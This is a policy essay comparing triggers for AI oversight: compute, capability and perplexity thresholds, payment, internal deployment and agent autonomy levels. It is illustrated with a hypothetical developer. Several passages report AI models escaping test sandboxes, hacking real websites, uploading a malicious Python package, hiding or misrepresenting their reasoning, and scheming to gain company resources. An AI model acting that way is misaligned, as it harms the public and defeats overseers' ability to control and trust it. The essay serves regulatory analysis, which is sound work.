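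*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate examples produced by a large one, can quickly reduce the compute needed to train a capable model. Suppose a large model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Using it to generate a trillion tokens of worked solutions takes about 2 × 10^24 operations, and training a model with 50 billion weights on them takes another 3 × 10^23. The small model's total is 2.3 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold. Counting the large model's training too would put the small model over the threshold, but the rule would then also cover every hobbyist who trains a model to imitate a large one.

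Developers can also use computation when a model answers instead of when they train it. *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it reasons at length or makes many attempts. None of the three compute thresholds it compares, from the EU, the UK and the revoked American order, accounts for this.

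Customers can do the same. If a model finds a certain software flaw in one attempt out of 200, a customer who pays for 500 independent attempts has about a 92% chance of finding it, while a customer who pays for one attempt with the same weights has a 0.5% chance. Spending is a useful signal here because a developer that bills by the token can see who is buying thousands of attempts. That is a reason to watch heavy spenders, but it doesn't justify triggering heavier oversight at the first payment.

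### Frontier models below the frontier threshold

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 training operations, and that some of those models advanced the frontier of AI capability. Many were far below that threshold, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Kaplan also wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of Claude's training computation have typically been too high. So training computation, which is supposed to be easy to verify, is easy to verify only for someone with access to the records.

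The disclosure is most damaging to duties that apply model by model. California's SB 53 requires a report on release for each new frontier model, and a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations falls below the law's threshold for that category. If Kaplan counted operations as SB 53 does, Anthropic owed no such report for most of its 2026 releases. The law also counts later fine-tuning, so the legal totals could be higher than Kaplan's. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, but the legal duty is meant for developers that wouldn't do so voluntarily.

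Duties that apply to the whole company work better, because one model above 10^26 operations is enough to make its developer a frontier developer. The word "most" suggests that at least one Claude model exceeded that threshold. If so, Anthropic's revenue would make it a large frontier developer, and it would owe a safety framework. But SB 53 requires that framework to cover the company's frontier models, so the compute threshold still determines which models it must cover.

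Suppose Harrow's second model uses better methods, takes 6 × 10^25 operations to train and is much better at hacking than the first. Harrow is still a frontier developer under California law because of its first model, but California would not require a release report for the second, more dangerous model. EU rules would cover both models. A new company that used the better methods from the start might never qualify as a frontier developer in California.

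Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 would help for a while. A more durable rule would cover companies based on their scale and apply the duties to their most capable models, regardless of how much computation each one took. Kaplan thinks computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, much of which consists of experiments that never become a product. Regulators can therefore use a company's total computing power to identify important developers, even when the size of the final training run is no longer a guide to which models are important. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by January 2027 on whether to update the definition.

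### Capability levels in company policies

A capability threshold applies regardless of how a model got its abilities. Developers name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, then test models for them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate key steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. If 6 out of 60 succeed without the model and 21 out of 60 succeed with it, the success rate rises from 10% to 35%, but someone still has to decide whether that increase is intolerable.

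| | Anthropic | OpenAI (April 2025 policy) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers covered | Faster AI research, biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, faster AI research, loss of control |
| When the company assesses them | In regular risk reports, with updates for some new models | Before outside release, and during development for the worst dangers | Before the first release outside Google |
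| What follows | A public argument about the level of risk and the safeguards | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at "Critical" | Safeguards, and a case that they are adequate |
| Who decides | Anthropic, though a trust that oversees it can request outside review | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Google's own governance bodies |

All three companies decide for themselves whether a model they want to release has reached the threshold. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, though California can penalise a large developer that breaks its own published framework.

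Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to keep to a fixed threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy required safeguards for each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put them in place in time. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and said the judgment had become "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Later that month it rewrote the whole policy around regular risk reports.

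The rewritten policy's threshold for AI research concerns a doubling of the 2018–2024 pace of progress. Readers could not tell whether this meant that AI models improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. The two can differ because researchers who design experiments twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to run them. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the pace at which models improve.

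On November 10, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as explaining that it relied on its overall progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a document saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner notes, both statements can be true. But it would be hard to write a law based on a threshold that a company can cross because of a forecast, since nobody else could tell when the duty began.

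Companies can also redraw their thresholds. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, points out that the company's threshold for novel biological weapons now considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find another way around it. A company may also treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed a threshold when it hasn't. That flexibility may produce sensible decisions, but it removes the main benefit of announcing a rule in advance.

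### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nonprofit evaluator METR has repeatedly checked Anthropic's judgments during 2026. It has tended to agree with the conclusions but doubt the arguments for them.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and crudely worded to reveal much. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

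The October review covered *misalignment*, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with this as METR's best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They attributed the low risk much less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic left some examples out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than readers of that version could tell.

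This is worrying because reassurance based on models' limited ability will not last as they improve. METR's review was also limited, because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

METR got much more access for its work on automated AI research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic was almost four months late in declaring it. Readers cannot determine whether they had, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration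 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

Better tests may not be available soon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Running the tests also carries risks. Mowshowitz writes that in one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, which the company noticed only when it later reviewed its records.

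METR's reviews suggest that a legal duty should not begin only when the developer decides its model is dangerous. The reviews don't show that Anthropic is worse than its competitors, and few companies have let outsiders look so closely.

### Perplexity as a common limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a measure somewhere between computation and capability. *Perplexity* describes how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. For each token, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

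*log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)*

This score is also called the model's *loss*, and lower is better. A score of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token, and 0.76 to about 47%. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's current test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68.

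In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. They could agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they were better able to understand and monitor AI behaviour, as shown by some concrete milestone. Unlike a compute threshold, such a limit would account for better algorithms. If the limit were 0.70, a company that reached it with a tenth of the usual computation would still be covered.

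Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but raised three objections. One was that perplexity measures pretraining and ignores reinforcement learning. He cited scores from Anthropic's general measure of capability, which 凤凰网科技 reports. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a falling perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. A perplexity limit could have stayed the same through most of the progress between them.

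Kaplan also thinks that companies could worsen a model's measured loss while barely reducing its real ability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A very capable model could do without the letter Z, and if it gave Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on any text containing the letter would be infinite and would satisfy every limit. An auditor would spot that trick, but detecting subtler ones might require reading the company's training code and data. Even without manipulation, scores are hard to compare because developers split text into tokens differently and longer tokens are harder to predict.

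The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also cites Kaplan's point that companies could use the wait to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues share that worry, since a company that saved up its discoveries could leap ahead once the limit was relaxed or broken.

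Kaplan would track perplexity alongside a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The added measures correspond more closely to the danger than perplexity does, but they reintroduce the measurement problems that METR found. Larsen and colleagues support even a simple perplexity limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, but Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify an enforcer.

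### Against a commercial trigger

| Trigger | When it would apply to Harrow | Evidence | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Before month 1 in the EU, and by the end of month 2 in the US | Model size, training data, chip records | Computer engineers |
| Perplexity limit | By month 4 | Score on an agreed set of unseen text | Auditors who can read training code |
| Capability threshold | From about month 4, with repeated tests | Experiments with the model | Specialists in weapons, hacking and AI research |
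| First payment | Month 14 | Payment records | Almost anyone |
| California's revenue threshold | Month 37 | Company accounts | Accountants |

Commercial triggers are the easiest to check and the last to apply. Better algorithms don't make these triggers outdated, because a sale is still a sale. A regulator with no technical staff could administer a payment trigger, but it would need specialists to judge any safety tests the trigger required. A payment trigger therefore avoids the need for specialists only if the duty it imposes is also simple, such as giving customers notice before withdrawing a product.

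Applying a compute threshold takes little more expertise than that, and the government would learn about Harrow's model more than a year before the first payment. The Claude figures show that compute can't be the only trigger for oversight. But a developer that stays below the threshold by using better methods has still trained a model that officials can test, and they would know which models to test if each large developer had to report its strongest one.

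## Models used inside the company before any sale

Harrow's engineers start using their model in month 5, nine months before anyone pays for it. If it is good enough at writing code and running experiments, Harrow may decide never to sell it. Heavier oversight triggered by payment would then never apply, however capable the model became.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define *internal deployment* as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. An AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers are its researchers. A model that does part of their job helps to build a better model, which can do more of it, so the company may gain more by keeping the model from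 competitors than by selling it.

Companies use models internally before releasing them. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. He also cites METR's May 2026 estimate that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

### How an unsold model can do harm

Thieves can steal a model as soon as its weights exist, which for Harrow is month 4. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that an internal model may be more valuable than anything the company has released. Protecting it properly can mean keeping it on computers with no internet connection, watching for disloyal employees and vetting suppliers. These measures cost money and slow engineers down, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to skimp on them. If security duties began with the first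 payment, Harrow's would start ten months after its model could first be stolen.

A model can also do damage while the company is using it internally. Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests, but their own staff often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Staff may also let an internal model change the company's code, start training runs or direct other models. Stix and colleagues are especially worried about *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. A scheming model that helped with AI research could gradually gain access to more of the company's resources while appearing to do its job.

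In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies turned out to have escaped internal testing environments, and some hacked real systems while pursuing a goal, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which Python programmers download code. People who had never used Claude could have installed it.

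Even if such behaviour is rare, it can occur often when a company uses its model heavily. Suppose Harrow tests its model in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment, and leaves a weak point to see whether the model will use it to reach outside. The model does so in 3% of the tests. The rate would be lower in ordinary work, because most tasks would give the model no such opening. But suppose the company's staff and automated agents gave the model a million tasks a day, and one in 10,000 offered a similar opening. If the model responded as it did in the tests, it would take about three such actions daily.

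Faster AI research is a less direct danger. If models do most of the work of building their successors, a company could reach dangerous capabilities before its safety staff or any government is ready. Outsiders would struggle to notice because the evidence is inside the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that an outside group had found Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic has published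 its own figures, but no law requires its competitors to do the same.

The most speculative danger is concentrated power. Stix and colleagues describe a company whose models improve each other so quickly that it gains enormous economic and political power before anyone outside notices, which could undermine democratic institutions. A two-month lead over public models seems far too short for that, though a lead matters more when research speeds up, because two months at twice the old pace produce four months' worth of progress.

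### The debate over unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described a debate in which some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning.

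The sources were anonymous, so readers can't tell how typical their views are. But some capabilities of unreleased models are publicly known. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. Anthropic is right about most of the dangers above. Withholding a model protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, since they can't open an account, but a spy could still steal the weights, and the model could still misbehave on the company's own computers.

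Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters for detecting misuse were not good enough. Anthropic also delayed full internal deployment of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Oversight triggered by release would cover only the first decision.

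### Fourteen days before research use

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also outlines possible legislation. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve its successors, and an agency could lengthen that period.

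Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effects for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

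Lifland estimates that Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run by six weeks will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. This is a median result from a forecasting model, and he stresses that it is very uncertain. He supports waiting periods but wants longer ones.

The estimates for the longer wait are based on the generous assumption that it applies to every incremental improvement. In practice, it may be unclear when an improved version counts as a new model. According to a document that Pistillo quotes, Anthropic used several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 internally while it was still training the model. Suppose Harrow saves a better version every week and each must wait 14 days. Its researchers would always have a version that is two weeks old, so the wait would slow them down without stopping them. If only a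 "significantly" better version had to wait, someone would have to decide when the weekly gains had added up to a significant improvement.

The wait also applies only to work on more capable models. Under Amodei's wording, Harrow could use a new model for accounting or customer service from the first day. Thieves could steal the model as easily during the wait as after it.

### American laws on internal use

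Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed AI laws in early 2025 and found that most uses of the word "deploy" could be read to cover more than public or commercial release. Later American laws are clearer. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define deployment as giving a model to a third party, and add separate duties for internal use.

Under both laws, a large frontier developer's safety framework must explain how it handles catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must review its risk assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months.

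*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies several weaknesses. Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to hours of use, the number of staff using the model or how much the company relies on it. Officials have no independent way to check the summaries, which don't have to include test results. Three months is also a long time for a model that changes every day. Harrow could assess its model in January, train it further on company code in February and connect it to new tools in March. By then the model might be much more capable, even if no single change was large enough to require an update under Harrow's own criteria.

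The revenue threshold creates an even larger gap. California's rules cover models that are not sold, but apply only to companies with high revenue from any source. Harrow starts using its model internally in month 5 but owes the state no summary of the internal risks until month 37. Calder, the laboratory with no revenue, might never owe one.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap, because it would require only large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use. Smaller developers would report incidents, which include finding that a model had deceived them outside a test to get around their controls.

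The bill's main safeguard for smaller developers is the Secretary of Commerce's power to suspend a model's internal use when it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. They would replace the unspecified criteria that ARI says the Trump administration has used to block releases.

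Only the largest developers would have a licensed verifier, who must refer an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours. For dangers at a small laboratory, the Secretary would rely on the company's own reports or on an employee who came forward.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, has a more extreme version of the same problem. It would make developers of advanced systems hand over code, training data and weights on request. But its ban on deploying a system without complying applies only when the system leaves the developer's custody, and officials can't request materials from a company they don't know about. New York partly solves this by requiring large developers to register. Officials then know which companies to ask, but they still don't know which models those companies are using.

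### "Own use" in the European Union

The EU's AI Act doesn't say clearly whether it covers internal deployment. Pistillo, who also worked on the Apollo report, calls this an open question but thinks the better reading is that the Act usually does.

His argument is simplest for AI systems, because putting one into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". If Harrow gives a coding assistant to engineers in a Dublin office, it has arguably put the assistant into service. Few duties would follow, though, because a coding assistant is not normally a high-risk system.

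The heavier duties would come from the model inside the assistant, and the Act applies to models only once a provider places them on the market. Pistillo relies on Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, under which a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools and access to other software to do much useful work, so companies nearly always build it into a system before using it internally. On this reading, Harrow's duties would begin in month 5 rather than month 10 if its Dublin engineers used the model.

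Pistillo also considers a broader argument, that using a model in one's own business counts as placing it on the market. The European Commission's guidelines give this some support, because their examples include models used for internal processes. But he admits that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" and would erase most of the difference between placing a product on the market and putting it into service.

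Recital 97 also states that the duties for models should not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that sorts Harrow's invoices would probably qualify for this exception, but one that writes code for its next chatbot probably would not, since Harrow needs the code to provide the chatbot. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which makes the exception even harder for Harrow to use. But the recital also excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market, so a company could argue that its internal model was still a prototype.

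The Act's exemption for testing and development ends once a system is in service, so it doesn't help a company that already relies on one. Its exemption for scientific research doesn't cover research aimed at products. To tell the two kinds of research apart, Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to deceive so they can study deception, but not a model that finds cheaper ways to train the next commercial model.

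He acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. CERN's particle accelerator is enormous but still scientific, and a discovery made out of curiosity may end up in a product. The Act also has geographical limits, so most of his arguments would no longer apply if Harrow kept the model in California and gave European staff neither the system nor its output.

Whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market affects how much regulators learn. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers submit detailed reports on a model's tests when they place it on the market. If internal use doesn't count, the Commission may get only a general description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents. It would still know that Harrow's model existed, because Harrow must notify the Commission about large training runs.

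### Objections to duties before release

Opponents of early oversight can object that rules on internal use would burden research. Harrow's scientists may train dozens of small models a month and discard most of them. If each model needed a risk assessment before anyone could try it, the scientists would run fewer experiments, including ones on safety.

That is a good reason not to regulate every experiment, but a law could apply only once staff use a model heavily. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* mentions a threshold based on the total computation a company uses to run a model. Suppose the threshold were 10^24 operations. Harrow's model has a trillion weights and needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so it would reach the threshold after 500 billion tokens. A thousand engineers each using five million tokens a day would get there in 100 days, while a team of ten would need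 27 years. Such a threshold would spare small experiments, but 100 days is a long time to leave a dangerous model unassessed, and even the team of ten could lose control of one.

Disclosure could also expose valuable secrets, such as training methods, through a leak, a hack or a public-records request. Other industries have had to solve this problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power stations, and drug companies give the FDA detailed trial results that their competitors would like to see. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, access similar to an employee's. That shows a company can give outsiders access without publishing everything they learn, although Anthropic chose its evaluators and can remove some information from their reports.

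The hardest objection to answer is that internal use is difficult to police. An internal model has no public users to complain about it, no journalists to test it and no competitors to study it, so officials depend heavily on employees. SB 53 protects staff who report serious dangers, but before the bill passed, Neil Chilson argued in *More on SB 53* that employees could easily abuse this protection. Someone facing dismissal could file a weak safety complaint and ask a court to freeze the dismissal, perhaps for months. He also warned that compulsory briefings to the board would give lawyers material for unrelated lawsuits, so companies would focus on protecting themselves in their paperwork.

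Chilson's proposed remedies, such as requiring evidence that the dismissal was linked to the report, would leave the basic protection in place. But whistleblowers can report only what they notice, and a model that hides its reasoning may mislead them too. Visiting inspectors and records of computing use would help, because neither depends on an employee being willing to risk their career.

### Reasons to postpone a release

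If duties begin at release, a developer can delay them by keeping its model internal. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that the most capable systems may then stay where oversight is weakest. The strength of this incentive depends on how much compliance would cost and how much the release would earn.

Suppose Harrow, an AI company, expects a new model to earn $30 million a month for a year, until a better one replaces it. Harrow would not delay release to avoid a $2 million safety report, because two days of delay would cost about as much. But if release also required $500 million in security upgrades, the model's $360 million in revenue would not cover them. Harrow might instead use the model internally for a year to build its successor, and sell only a weaker model. Thieves would have just as much reason to steal the stronger model's weights, but Harrow would have avoided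 the upgrades meant to protect them.

If oversight begins when a company charges for a model, the company has the same reason to keep the model internal as it would if oversight began at release. It can also avoid the duty by releasing the model for free. There is little evidence so far that companies withhold models to escape regulation. Anthropic attributed its recent delays to weak safeguards, and current American rules mostly require inexpensive disclosures at release. The incentive to withhold models would be much stronger if Congress required a licence or expensive security at release but nothing earlier.

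Amodei's proposal to require a risk assessment at the start of internal use would remove most of this incentive. A company that had already assessed and secured its model would avoid little extra work by delaying release. Release would still require some further safeguards, such as filters against misuse, because people outside the company would gain access. The company could also try to postpone the assessment by describing everyday work as testing, so the law would need to define how much internal use counts as deployment.

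## Degree of autonomy

The danger from an internal model depends only partly on how many hours it is used. Harrow's engineers might read every line of code the model suggests, or let it run experiments overnight unsupervised. Lawmakers could use this difference as the trigger, adding duties as a system does more without a person's approval. American road-safety regulators already do something similar with cars.

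### Driving automation levels

The usual scale comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International. It sorts driving features by how they divide the work between a person and the car.

| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and reacts | Takes over after a failure | Where it works |
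|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | A person who stays ready | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

The biggest change in driving automation comes between Levels 2 and 3. As the plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* explains, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

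Manufacturers assign the levels. According to SAE International, no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level, so the level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. A Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. Someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car still counts as the person ready to take over. One car can also have features at different levels, such as cruise control at Level 1 and automatic valet parking at Level 4.

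The standard is voluntary, but regulators have built binding duties on it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires the companies it names to report certain crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Suppose a car hits a fence, causes $3,000 of damage and needs a tow truck, but nobody is hurt and no airbag opens. The company must report the crash within five days if the system was Level 3 or higher, but doesn't have to report it if the system was Level 2. That deadline would move to the middle of the following month if the car could be driven away. A death requires a report within five days at either level.

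NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers prototypes and, unlike California's robotaxi fare permits, applies whether or not passengers pay. It attributes its stricter criteria to the higher level of automation and to driverless operation. Companies that violate the order can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

### Five levels for AI agents

An AI *agent* is a system that can take actions, such as running code or sending messages. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designed it to operate without the user's involvement. Each of the paper's five levels corresponds to a role for the user.

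Suppose Harrow's coding agent has to repair the checkout page of an online shop. In the table below, the model and its tools stay the same, and only its permissions change.

| Level | User's role | What the agent may do | What the programmer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggest code on request | Plans the repair and makes every change |
| 2 | Collaborator | Do part of the repair, such as writing tests | Does the rest, and can take over the agent's part |
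| 3 | Consultant | Plan and carry out the repair, asking for advice | Comments on the plan and answers questions |
| 4 | Approver | Do the repair alone, but stop before changing the live site | Approves or rejects that step |
| 5 | Observer | Do the repair and put it on the live site | Reads the logs, and can switch the agent off |

At Level 1, the programmer has a chance to catch the agent's mistake before it reaches a customer, while at Level 5 a customer may be the first to notice it. Both setups use the same model weights and the same programmer's subscription, so neither testing the model nor checking payment records would distinguish them.

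Autonomy also differs from the range of things an agent can do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator. It has high autonomy but little power to do harm. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has less autonomy but could do more harm.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent to an independent body, such as a government agency or METR, with evidence that it stays at or below a given level. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. The certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and environment, so giving the agent access to a new database could invalidate it.

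To find an agent's level, testers would first let it work alone, then add human help until it reached a pass mark. If the pass mark is 80%, an agent that scores 85% alone is Level 5. One that scores 60% alone, but 82% when a user can approve or reject its actions, is Level 4. This method works for an agent that stops and waits for permission, but it understates the autonomy of an unreliable agent that never asks. An agent that fails 40% of its tasks would miss Level 5 even if nobody was checking its work. A safety rule should count the approvals that the software enforces, regardless of how well the agent performs.

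A law would also have to specify which scale it uses. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares scales based on the agent's performance, the agent's role and the user's role. "Collaborator" is Level 3 on a scale that describes the AI's role but Level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a guide for organisations that build their own agents, adopts Feng and colleagues' scale and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

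### How much autonomy people allow

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use agents built on Claude. It draws on sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and on 998,481 actions by agents that customers built. To protect privacy, Claude classified the data and researchers did not read the conversations.

Claude Code usually works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, but its longest stretches of work have grown. In early October 2025, one stretch in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by early January, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The increase was steady, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent with more. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while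 the number of users was growing quickly. Duration is a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model can finish the same unsupervised work sooner.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

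A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions taken by the customers' agents. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, which are harder to supervise.

These shares are uncertain. Claude sometimes mistakenly detected human involvement, and it could not see later reviews in a customer's own software. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. The data also cover only one company's models, and nearly half of the customers' actions were in software engineering, where people can check results more easily than in law or medicine.

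A later Anthropic study of Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, up to April 2026. It reports that users average 20 hours a week with the tool, and examines whether people without formal coding experience can direct it through complex work. This matters for oversight because someone who can't read code can approve it without being able to check it.

### Singapore's framework for agents

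In January 2026, Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that use agents, and expanded it in May. The framework distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its *action-space*, the actions its tools and permissions allow. More autonomy makes errors more likely, while the damage depends on factors such as whether the agent can access sensitive data and whether its actions are reversible.

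The framework describes four degrees of human involvement, adapted from Feng and colleagues, ranging from approving everything to only observing. It recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. It also suggests refusing an action by default if the approver can't be reached.

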